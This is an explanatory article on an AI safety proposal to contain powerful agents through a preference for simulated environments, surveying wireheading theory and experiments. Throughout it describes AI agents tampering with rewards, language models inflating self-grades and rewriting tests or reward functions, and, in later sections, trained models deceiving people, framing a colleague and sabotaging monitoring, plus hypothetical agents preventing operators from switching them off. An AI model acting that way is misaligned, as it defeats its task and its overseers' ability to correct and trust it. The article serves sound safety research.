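# Containing powerful agents through a preference for simulated environments

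## The proposal and the concepts it rests on

Containment through simulated environments is an AI safety proposal for limiting a powerful artificial agent's effects on the world. A simulated environment, or virtual world, is a world produced by computation, and its events need not match anything outside it. Some agents would accept such a world in place of the real one, and some might prefer it. AI researchers usually regard this trait as a design fault, because an agent that settles for false inputs stops doing its job. The proposal would use the trait as a safeguard, because an agent that can achieve all its goals inside a simulation may have little reason to act outside it.

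A robot that receives one point for every minute its camera shows a tidy room can earn points by picking up the clothes and books, or by hanging a photograph of a tidy room in front of the lens. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a formal version of this choice. An agent walks around a grid and earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. Certain squares add a fake diamond to its field of view. The agent earns most by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without bringing any real ones. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes a milder, real case in which a robot gripper learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it seemed to be holding the object.

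### Agents, rewards and horizons

An agent is a system that chooses actions in response to what it receives from its environment. In Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, the environment sends the agent observations, which carry information, and a reward, which is a number. The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can. For a robot that has a camera and receives points, the camera image is the observation and the points are the reward.

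Utility is also a number, but it comes from a function that the agent already holds and uses to rank outcomes. A reward maximiser tries to maximise a signal it receives, while a utility maximiser applies its own function. If that function is about the state of the room, a photograph scores nothing. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) instead defines utility over the agent's history of actions and observations, and a function of that kind can give a convincing photograph the maximum score.

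An agent's horizon is how far into the future it counts reward or utility. Ring and Orseau express this with a weight w(t, k), the importance at time t of what happens at a later step k. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected value of

Σ w(t, k) · u(hₖ),

where hₖ is the history up to step k and u(hₖ) is its utility. Their reward-seeking agent gives every step up to a fixed limit a weight of 1 and ignores the rest. Their goal-seeking agent halves the weight with each further step. The second scheme is a form of discounting, and the discount rate is the share of value that a reward loses for each step of delay. At a rate of 1 per cent per step, a point that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point today.

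An agent has an instrumental reason to do something when doing it helps with a further goal. Under Everitt and colleagues' test, the agent must be able to bring an event about, and the event must raise the reward the agent observes. Staying switched on passes this test for almost any agent that collects reward over time. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares credit the AI theorist Steve Omohundro with the claim that advanced systems of any design would by default have instrumental reasons to gather computing power and other resources, even if their final goals are harmless.

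Reward hacking, reward tampering and wireheading are overlapping terms for misdirected reward-seeking, and their definitions vary between authors. Reward hacking, the broadest term, means getting high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Reward tampering is reward hacking that interferes with the process that computes or delivers the reward. Wireheading is reward tampering in which the agent gives itself the maximum reward directly. The word comes from experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains through an electrode. Everitt and colleagues recount that the rats pressed the button until they forgot to eat and sleep.

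The photograph counts as tampering with the input to the reward process. The camera still works and shows whatever is in front of it, but on the analysis of Everitt and colleagues, the photograph has changed how the image relates to the state of the room, which is the feature that matters for the task.

Boxing means confining an AI with physical and software barriers that limit what it can affect and communicate. Turchin (2021) reports that people in the field consider boxing a low-quality solution by itself, and recommends it as an additional measure, with several layers of defence modelled on the safety engineering of nuclear power plants.

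### Four dispositions that are easy to confuse

"Content with a simulation" can describe at least four kinds of agent, and they behave differently.

An agent may be indifferent to whether its inputs are real. If it earns points for seeing a clean floor, for example, it may value the points it gets from a photograph of one just as much. Ring and Orseau study four kinds of agent and conclude that three are interested "only in some inner value". All three would use a delusion box, the paper's term for any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its inputs before it receives them.

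A different agent may prefer self-made inputs for their own sake. It would choose the photograph even if tidying earned more points. An ordinary reward signal contains no bonus for self-made inputs, so a designer who wanted this preference would have to add one or find a training method that produced the preference.

An agent may instead have goals about a specified virtual world. Suppose that its utility function counts the tidy rooms in a particular simulated house, run by a particular program. The agent is not deceived, because its goal concerns actual events in a computation. A photograph of the simulated house would not satisfy it, just as a photograph of a clean kitchen would not satisfy a person who wants a clean kitchen. The agent cares about the physical room only where the room affects that computation.

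Finally, an agent may be myopic, meaning that it cares about nothing beyond the current episode, a stretch of activity with a definite end. Myopia does not restrict what the agent cares about during the episode. A myopic robot whose episode ends at six o'clock might care a great deal about the real room until then and not at all about what happens afterwards.

Indifference and a preference for self-made inputs are especially hard to tell apart from the outside. Suppose the robot counts points over the next 100 minutes without discounting. Tidying takes 10 minutes and succeeds nine times in ten, so its expected return is 0.9 × 90 = 81 points. Hanging the photograph takes one minute and works 99 times in 100, so its expected return is 0.99 × 99 = 98 points. If someone puts a guard around the lens, so that hanging the photograph takes 40 minutes and works half the time, its expected return falls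 to 0.5 × 60 = 30 points. The table also includes an agent that counts each self-made point three times and one that cares only about the room itself.

| Agent | Tidying the room | Photograph, open lens | Photograph, guarded lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to the source of its inputs | 81 | 98 | 30 |
| Prefers self-made inputs (weight of 3) | 81 | 294 | 90 |
| Cares about the room itself | 81 | 0 | 0 |

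The indifferent agent and the agent with the preference both hang the photograph when the lens is open, so an observer could not tell them apart. The indifferent agent goes back to tidying if the lens is guarded, because it had chosen the simulation only for being easy to reach. Its choice also depends on the length of the episode. If the episode lasts only eight minutes, tidying earns an indifferent agent nothing before the end, while hanging the photograph on the open lens still earns about seven points.

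It follows that containment built on indifference lasts only as long as the simulation remains the better option for the agent. A recent experiment suggests that small penalties can affect the behavior of trained systems too. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents on a grid puzzle that required them to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the task reward, worth at most 1 point, the agents earned a little extra for relieving artificial "needs", up to 0.75 points per episode. When Metoyer added an action that reset the needs, agents solved the puzzle in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In the runs that tested a penalty of 0.1 points for each reset, every agent solved the puzzle.

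Metoyer worked out, however, that the best policy with the reset available was to use it once or twice and then solve the puzzle anyway. The agents instead gave up the larger reward and ended up acting almost at random, so they were not making the robot's calculation. The result shows that an easy source of satisfaction can disrupt learning, which is weaker than showing that a capable agent would choose satisfaction over the task.

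### From design failure to safeguard

The usual objection to an agent that pursues reward itself is that its designers meant the reward to stand for something else. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, trace the problem to an ambiguity that more data cannot remove. When people send a large reward because they like some state of the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward instead. Every observation fits both interpretations, because the reward arrived each time the people were satisfied.

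Failure in this sense means failing at the task, which need not be dangerous. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to have arrived, and stops driving. The owner can no longer use the car as a taxi, but a car that stays parked is less likely to run someone over.

The reversed reading starts from that observation. An early version appeared around 2012 in a comment thread on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. One commenter suggested that instead of putting possibly unfriendly AIs into boxes, "we can put a box with eternal bliss inside the ...". The argument was that reactor designers of the 1950s had concentrated on preventing meltdowns and given too little thought to limiting the damage if one happened, and that an AI that collapses into bliss when its other safeguards fail would limit the damage. The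 cognitive scientist Joscha Bach later jokingly named a related idea the "Lebowski theorem", the claim that no superintelligent system will bother with a task that is harder than hacking its own reward.

*wireheading as containment*, a post by ckl on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the argument at greater length. In ckl's view, the outside world is slow, noisy and physically constrained, while a simulation the system runs for itself has none of these drawbacks, so any capable system that reflects on its own workings should come to favour the simulation. ckl thinks it important that the system reaches this preference through its own reasoning, since a system that recognised a trap might find a way round it. In the terms used above, this is an argument from indifference and price. It gives no reason to expect the preference to survive if the simulation became resource-intensive or unreliable.

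A box has to hold against an agent that may be trying to leave, whereas in this approach the agent's own goals are supposed to keep it in. The two can be combined, and a goal can also refer to a boundary directly. For example, the post *AI that doesn’t want to get out* sketches a question-answering machine that has a week and a volume of ten thousand cubic metres. Its overall goal is to leave the world as it would have been if the machine had spent that week in another universe. One reply objected that such separation is physically impossible, because anything with mass or heat affects its surroundings.

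The human version of this choice is the experience machine. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a device that could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank, unaware that none of it was happening. He expected most people to refuse because they want to do things, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* cites two surveys in which 84 and 71 per cent of respondents refused. It is less clear what the refusals show, since about a third of the refusers in the first survey seemed to ignore the terms of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Nozick had told readers to set aside the question of who would service the machines. People can do that in a thought experiment, but an artificial agent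 planning a long stay in a simulation has good reason to ask who maintains the hardware and who might switch it off.

### Three conditions for containment

For the arrangement to confine a powerful agent and be worth building, three things have to be true at once.

The proposal requires the agent to choose the simulation even when it could act in the real world. Tomasik (2014) suggests, while calling the argument speculative, that many agents would not. Some would be too simple to discover how to fake their inputs, and others would be clever enough to see that faking them would defeat their current goals. However, *Superintelligence and wireheading* raises the possibility that even an agent with a utility function about the real world could wirehead if one part of its program became much more capable than the rest.

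Once the agent has the simulation, it must have no reason to act outside it. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, notes that wireheading could be benign if the AI stopped doing anything, and dangerous if a powerful AI took steps to prevent people from interrupting it. The robot faces a small version of this problem if somebody is due to come in after 50 minutes and take the photograph down, because locking the door would protect the other half of its points. One reply to the "eternal bliss" comment warned that the AI might kill its operators before they could turn it off, and another that it might work faithfully for years until it had the power to make its bliss permanent. ckl concedes that, on existing hardware, a system locked into high reward would still have something extremely valuable to protect.

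The arrangement must still give people something useful. A participant in the LessWrong thread remarked that a dead watchdog will never maul anyone, but it can't guard a house either. The question-answering machine in *AI that doesn’t want to get out* is supposed to be useful by leaving behind a printed book with a cure for AIDS. One reader thought the design sounded safe but would probably not produce the cure. If it did, the book would have to leave the box and people would have to act on it, which would give the machine a way to affect the outside world.

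## Which agents choose false inputs over the real world

Containment requires the agent to choose the simulation when the real world is also available. Ring and Orseau study that choice in an idealised setting. They consider an extremely capable agent with each of four goals and ask which versions would falsify their own inputs. They offer arguments more often than full proofs, but most of the arguments are short enough to check by hand.

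### The agent and the delusion box

Besides the utility function u and the horizon weights w, the agent has a prior, ρ. The prior assigns a probability to every program that could be producing the agent's observations, and each new observation rules out the programs that would have produced something else. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected weighted utility under these probabilities, assuming that it will also choose this way at every later step.

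No computer could carry out this calculation. Ring and Orseau use it because only an uncomputable agent can be sure of finding the best strategy, so it is a useful limiting case for agents people could build. If the prior gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ and the utility is a reward signal, the agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal reinforcement learner (an agent that learns from reward).

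The agent's surroundings have two parts. The inner environment is the world proper, and it produces an observation oᵉ. The delusion box stands between that world and the agent, and runs a program d that turns one observation into another, so that the agent receives

o = d(oᵉ).

Each action is a pair, a = (d, aᵉ), where d is the program for the box and aᵉ is the agent's action on the inner environment. At first, d leaves every observation unchanged. For the tidying robot, aᵉ would be an arm movement and d would be code between the camera and the rest of the robot. An agent that uses the box still sends some aᵉ to the inner environment at every step.

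The box is attractive under the assumptions that the inner environment cannot access the program and that the agent has explored enough to be sufficiently confident that the box exists. The four agents differ only in what they score and when.

| Agent | Utility at each step | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | All steps up to a fixed limit, equally |
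| Goal seeker | 1 when its observations meet the goal, which can happen only once | All steps, each worth half as much as the one before |
| Prediction seeker | 1 when it has correctly predicted its latest input | All steps up to a fixed limit, equally |
| Knowledge seeker | Higher for histories that its prior made less probable | One step, a fixed distance ahead |

### When the box becomes the better bet

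The reinforcement learner can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P(DB) be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects without the box. Using the box is worth at least P(DB) per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P(DB) · r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) · 1, which generously supposes that ordinary behaviour would earn full reward in any world without a box. The agent prefers the box when

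P(DB) > P(DB) · r̄ + 1 − P(DB), or P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.1 will therefore use the box by the time it is about 53 per cent sure that the box exists. The threshold rises to 67 per cent for an average reward of 0.5 and 91 per cent for 0.9. The agent may switch sooner, since the calculation's assumptions favour the real world. If ordinary behaviour earned r̄ whether or not there was a box, and a failed attempt to use the box earned nothing, the agent would switch as soon as P(DB) exceeded r̄, which is only 10 per cent for the agent with the lowest average reward. A higher average reward means the agent must be more confident that the box exists before it tries to use it, but an agent that is certain will use the box whenever its average reward is below 1.

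The goal seeker cares about speed, because each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose that the shortest run of observations that would count as success has length |o⁺|, and that the honest route takes l steps. Faking success is worth at least P(DB) · 2^(−|o⁺|), and the honest route is worth at most 2^(−l). The goal seeker will use the box by the time

P(DB) > 2^(|o⁺| − l).

If three observations are enough and the honest route takes ten steps, the threshold is 2⁻⁷, or about 0.008. This agent would bet on a box that it thinks has a 1 per cent chance of existing. The threshold is this low mainly because the agent discounts steeply. If each step of delay reduced the value by only 1 per cent, the threshold would be 0.99⁷, or about 0.93.

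The prediction seeker uses the box to make its inputs predictable. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, so the agent makes roughly −log₂ ρ(q) mistakes before it settles on the true program q. A complicated world has a tiny prior probability, so the agent makes many mistakes before it learns how that world works. It makes fewer before it learns that the world contains some delusion box, because that hypothesis is much broader. If the true world had a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and all worlds with a box had a combined prior of 2⁻²⁰, the agent would come to believe in the box after about 20 mistakes but would need about 1,000 to understand the world. It would stop learning about the world long before that, program the box to output something like endless zeros, and predict zeros.

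The knowledge seeker has nearly the opposite goal. It looks for unexpected observations because those rule out the most programs. It can learn little from a box that runs its own code, beyond the fact that its world contains a box, whereas observing the inner environment can rule out more programs. Ring and Orseau conclude that an optimal knowledge seeker will not use the box consistently, and that this kind of agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence.

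The computer scientist Bill Hibbard notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that the argument assumes the box's programs cannot generate random observations. A box with a source of true randomness could supply endless surprises. Hibbard also considers the design too specialised, and expects it to have harmful side effects, such as prying into people's secrets, as he does for powerful agents generally. The agent keeps investigating the real world, which suits Ring and Orseau but makes it a poor fit for containment. A rich simulation written by someone else might keep it occupied for longer than a box that it has to program itself.

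### What a deluded agent still sees

The reinforcement learner's observation consists of a reward and everything else, and it needs to overwrite only the reward. The robot's camera would still show the untidy room accurately while its points counter showed the maximum score. Ring and Orseau compare this to human drug use, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason and to take in information. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker score their observations, so they have to replace those observations and can no longer see the real world.

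This difference matters for containment because a blinded agent can still send actions to the inner environment but cannot see their effects or notice that someone is about to interfere. The reinforcement learner can still see and act. In the basic model it has no use for either ability, because nothing in the inner environment can affect the box. Both become useful once the environment can rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau argue that the reinforcement learner then behaves like a survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its code unmodified.

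The reinforcement learner also needs only a single number, not a virtual world, to choose false inputs. In *AIXIjs* (2017), a JavaScript demonstration of agents like AIXI, one tile on a grid lets the agent replace every later reward with a number of about 10¹⁶, far more than it could earn through ordinary play. Such an agent would choose false inputs without being absorbed in a simulation, so its designers could not count on an elaborate virtual world to occupy it.

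### Goals that refer to the world behind the inputs

The three agents that use the box score their inputs regardless of where they came from. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed computing utility in two steps. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its observations and actions, then scores the state of the world according to that model. It needs to include its actions so that it can account for its own use of the box. The robot would see a tidy room, know that it had written the picture itself, and leave its estimate of the real room unchanged.

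Hibbard arrived at the idea by thinking about his dogs. He couldn't see them but believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared about the dogs themselves rather than about seeing them. A film on television would change what he saw but not that belief, because he knows films are make-believe.

One of his worked examples is a world with a single true-or-false value that stays the same for four steps and then takes a fresh random value. The agent earns 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next value, and it can use the box to overwrite what it sees. If it keeps watching the real value, it is right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the other, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it permanently overwrites its observations, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5, so it doesn't use the box. The prediction seeker has almost the same task, but it does use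 the box, because it predicts its own inputs instead of the value behind them.

Hibbard acknowledges that he gives examples rather than a general proof. The argument also depends on the world being unpredictable. In a deterministic world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would gain nothing from further observation. It would no longer have this reason to refuse the box, though that would not give it a reason to use the box.

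A harder problem is that the designer has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. A designer might ask for John Smith to be healthy, but the agent can act on this only if it finds something in its model that matches "John Smith" and "healthy". *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) points out that even with a match, an agent that later replaces its model can no longer apply the goal unless it translates the goal into the new terms. The agent can easily restate temperature as the movement of atoms, but other concepts may have no such equivalent. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that the design needs an accurate model but replies that agents with bad models will fail in much simpler ways. He gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

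### Learning the goal from rewards

Rewarding an agent is much easier than writing down a utility function for something like human happiness. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) try to keep that convenience with an agent that treats each reward as evidence about what a person, the "principal", wants. The agent then tries to bring about what the principal wants rather than pursuing the reward itself.

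This change does not remove the problem, as Everitt and Hutter's chess example shows. The agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the principal wants it to avoid losing, in which case a loss is worth −1, and a 1/3 chance that the principal wants it to lose, in which case a loss is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. If the agent loses on purpose and also fixes its reward sensor to report 1, it will treat the false report as proof that the principal wanted a loss. It therefore values this plan at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further constraint, their agent chooses exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

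The constraint compares two predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will report reward r in state s. C(r | s) is the probability that r is the state's true value, given what the agent currently believes about the principal's wishes. The agent may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s to which the action might lead. In the chess example, a loss with the sensor fixed gives a report of 1 with certainty, while the agent believes there is only a 1/3 chance that a loss is really worth 1. The two predictions disagree, so the constraint forbids the action. With an honest sensor they agree, but losing now has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position.

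Under this constraint, the agent evaluates actions only by the expected utility of the resulting state, not by the reward it would observe. It can still learn from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk. Deciding to open the fridge should not change one's estimate of whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. In this analogy, the constraint forbids opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

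Their proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and they leave open how to give an agent beliefs that reliably satisfy the constraint. An agent that learns what people value may also find ways to influence those people. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that the agent might give them a drug that makes its job easier.

A reward maximiser can also refuse the box out of caution. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) considers an agent that cannot tell whether its reward depends on its operators' satisfaction or on the number typed at a keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out. A sufficiently pessimistic agent judges each plan by the least favourable explanation it takes seriously. Seizing the keyboard would earn little if the reward depends on satisfaction, so the agent leaves it alone. It still seeks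 reward, and it would lose this reason to hold back if it became certain that its reward depended on the typed number.

### A matter of goals and not of intelligence

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* sorts agents by the input to their utility functions, which can be the state of the environment or the agent's observations, actions or internal states. A reward maximiser scores one part of its observations. Everitt and Hutter apply the distinction to Nozick's experience machine and conclude that a reward maximiser would enter the machine and a utility maximiser would not.

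A utility maximiser reliably refuses the box only if its utility function depends on the world beyond its sensors. The goal seeker has its own utility function but uses the box anyway, because that function depends only on its observations. Everitt and Hutter also construct a utility function over states of the world that favours self-delusion, because the agent's sensors are part of the world and the function scores whatever they report.

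Greater intelligence does not in itself favour the box, because the same planning ability can serve a goal that leads an agent into the box or one that leads it away. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI, which would use the box, as the upper bound on Legg and Hutter's measure of machine intelligence. But that measure scores every agent by the reward it collects, so a reward maximiser must score highest. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to a wide class of other utility functions and proves that optimal policies exist for them.

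### Does every capable agent end up wireheading?

Bach, in his "Lebowski theorem", and ckl, in an argument for containment, both suggest that a sufficiently capable agent will come to prefer easy, self-made satisfaction. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, reports a similar belief, that any system intelligent enough to understand and change itself would produce its own counterfeit reward and do nothing useful.

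The argument that an agent would choose false inputs over the real world is strong for reward maximisers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares them to a bear that performs tricks for fish until it realises that it can take the fish. The comparison works because the bear wanted the fish, whereas an agent that wanted the trick itself to go well would gain nothing by taking them.

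In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Omohundro imagines a chess program whose goal is to win as many games as possible and which keeps a count of its wins in memory. It could increase the count directly. But if it represents winning correctly, it will predict that a version of itself that spends its time raising the count will win fewer games, and it will work to avoid becoming that version. More generally, an agent judges any change to its goals by its current goals.

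Hibbard proves a version of this principle for agents that discount at a constant rate, whose code the environment cannot access, and that modify themselves only for a strict improvement. His proof shows that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) strengthens this result by giving value functions for which every optimal policy leaves the agent essentially unmodified. It also describes two faulty kinds of value function that designers are likely to write if they overlook self-modification.

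Protecting an agent's goal from change does not stop the agent from falsifying its inputs. Ring and Orseau note that even a Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful, would not be stopped from using the delusion box. A reward maximiser's existing goal already makes the box attractive. Self-understanding helps such an agent find the box, whereas it helps the chess program see why changing the counter is pointless.

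Yampolskiy doubts that real agents could judge self-modifications well enough. Even with 99 per cent accuracy, an agent would be wrong about one in a hundred, and a superintelligent machine might make trillions of decisions per second. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one error in a hundred self-modifications would be about 63 per cent. But most decisions are not self-modifications, and an agent that knows its own error rate can leave its goals alone. A mistaken change could also give the agent almost any other goal, including a more dangerous one, instead of leading to wireheading.

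He also suggests that an agent that fully understood its own design might see its real aim as fulfilling goals in general, and so switch to an easier goal. That would follow only if its utility function rewarded fulfilling whatever goal it had, which a function that counts chess wins does not do. Real programs may lack such a clear function. Yampolskiy's early example is Eurisko, a self-modifying program that Doug Lenat developed in the late 1970s. It once changed its own rules so that avoiding errors counted as much as making discoveries, and then did nothing for the rest of the night.

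The general claim therefore fails, although it holds for a large and important class of agents. Designers cannot count on a dangerous agent losing interest in the world by itself, because an agent with firm goals about the world has a reason to refuse the simulation, and becoming more capable does not remove that reason. Reward maximisers pose the opposite problem. *Embedded Agency* observes that an advanced one will keep working against each method designers try to stop it from wireheading. A designer who wanted the agent to choose false inputs could rely on that persistence, but the agent would also resist any attempt to take those inputs away.

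## What trained systems do when they can tamper with their reward

Ring and Orseau's agents use the delusion box because they can calculate that it will increase their reward. Trained systems learn from past reward and plan far less well, so only experiments can show whether they also take false rewards. What a system does after taking a false reward matters just as much for containment. It might stop acting, go back to its task or hide what it did, and the tampering itself looks the same in each case.

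Most of the experiments with large language models count reward tampering (such as rewriting the tests that score the work) together with other reward hacking (such as copying a leaked answer).

### Small worlds with a false reward

In Everitt and colleagues' diamond-collecting gridworld, an agent that has filled its view with fake diamonds and reached the goal area has no reason to do anything else. The containment proposal is meant to produce this outcome, but it is easy to achieve in the gridworld because no one there could take the fake diamonds away.

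The tomato-watering world in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike and colleagues, 2017) is a small delusion box. The agent's job is to water tomato plants, but it can use a bucket to change its view so that every plant looks watered. Its reward depends on how the plants look, while a hidden score tracks whether they are actually watered. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave this world to four language models as a grid of text. The prompts listed the possible actions but did not explain the goal or the reward. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps.

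| Model | Reward the model observed | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Highest possible (approximate) | 55 | 15 |

Three of the models collected reward for watering they had not done. Honest watering earns at most about 15, so a reward near 55 requires the agent to keep the false view for most of the episode. No model came close to 55, which suggests that none had settled on keeping the false view. Some may have found the bucket by chance without understanding its effect.

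Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on a boat race with a different flaw, though they trained none on the tomato world. The boat was meant to complete laps, but the models learned to step back and forth over a single square that gave a reward. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters collected about 22 points of reward this way, while their hidden score ended near 0 out of 50. They kept repeating the trick and never discovered that full laps gave more reward.

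*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) reports some of the first experiments on agents that could alter their own workings. The experiments reused the AIXIjs grid and added three versions of its reward-replacing tile. One rewrites the function that turns states of the world into rewards. The other two falsify what the agent sees, one by replacing each observation and the other by changing the function that produces observations. The agents had limited computing power and did not always notice that they could tamper, but they did so consistently once they planned far enough ahead.

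Majha and colleagues also describe, but did not test, a possible weakness in Hibbard's model-based utility functions. If the agent stores its beliefs in memory and can edit that memory, it could give itself whichever belief gives the highest utility. A cleaning robot would then believe that the room was tidy without needing a photograph.

After visiting the tile, the agent in these grids kept wandering with its reward secure. It had nothing to defend and nobody to deceive, so a harmless agent and a dangerous one would have behaved the same way.

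### Language models that grade themselves

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, by David Africa and Hans Ting, contains a proof and an experiment. They consider an agent whose reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends on its observations, which the agent can influence directly. They assume that a wireheading action is available in every state and always yields an expected reward of 1, while honest work yields at most r, which is less than 1.

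Let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward one step later counts for γ times as much. An agent that wireheads at every step collects

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

An agent that works honestly for one step and then does as well as it possibly can collects at most

r + γ/(1 − γ).

The first total is larger by at least 1 − r. For example, if r and γ are both 0.9, the totals are 10 and 9.9. The difference does not depend on γ, so a patient agent loses as much from an honest step as an impatient one.

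The proof makes the strong assumption that wireheading is always available. If nobody can ever remove the option, the agent never needs to protect it. The proof therefore shows when an agent will choose the false reward, but does not cover the circumstances in which that choice could become dangerous.

Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news stories in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds. In the control condition, the reward was an external score for the answer. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

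The effect was largest for summaries, where quality is hardest to judge. Under self-grading, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 under self-grading and about 0.55 in the honest condition. Ordinary overconfidence could account for more than half of the inflation under self-grading, and control over the reward added about 0.37. Inflation for film reviews was only about 0.20 under self-grading. In the honest condition, it was near zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic.

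Llama mostly abandoned its tasks under self-grading. Mistral inflated its grades too, but still got about 75 per cent of the arithmetic right. The models gave up no reward by doing the task, because each one wrote its answer before grading it, but accuracy could still fall because the reward no longer depended on it.

The experiment clearly shows that small models, at least, can learn to take a false reward, since both did. It cannot show whether they would then protect that reward or use their freedom for anything else, because each round ended with the grade.

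### Does cheating spread to other misconduct?

A model that only inflated its own reward would be useless but safe. The main evidence against containment comes from experiments in which learning to cheat on one task changed how models behaved in other situations.

An early example is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024), in which researchers trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function in a setting they had not trained on. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that this happened in less than 1 per cent of cases, but neither retraining on honest behaviour nor training for harmlessness eliminated it. The assessment's main reservation is that ordinary training may not produce such an artificial sequence of tasks.

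Anthropic studied reward hacking in the coding environments it uses to train its own products, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, models that learned to hack their rewards became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misconduct "emergent misalignment". Further training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

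Other researchers could not repeat the study exactly because Anthropic's models and training environments are private. Three groups ran similar experiments on open models and got different results.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four models at the UK AI Security Institute on programming problems with exploitable tests. In one version, the prompt described the tests' weaknesses and told the model not to use them. In another, the models learned about the weaknesses beforehand from roughly 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and research papers. As a control, they ran the same training with the weaknesses removed.

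All four models learned to cheat in the first version, though not at every training setting, and two did in the second. Six tests then measured other misconduct. In one, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that its role will grow if a human colleague is caught breaking the rules, and it can invent a violation. The worst model in the second version framed the colleague in 65 per cent of trials. Its average over all six tests was 12.8 per cent, and about 11 of those points came from this test.

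Misconduct spread in some runs, but unevenly. It rose clearly above the control in a model with 32 billion parameters. The result was less certain for the 7-billion-parameter model, because its control had also drifted towards misconduct. When Golechha and colleagues combined the prompt with the documents, misconduct in their largest model fell.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a more consistent effect in Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hinted in the prompt at ways to cheat. Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to or where the researchers had closed the loopholes.

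By contrast, Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found that cheating hardly spread to other misconduct. They trained two large models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, on a varied set of coding tasks and let them discover the exploits on their own. Both came to cheat frequently, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before it began. Yet their scores on Anthropic's six misconduct tests stayed near zero, except on one test that Kimi had also sometimes failed before the training.

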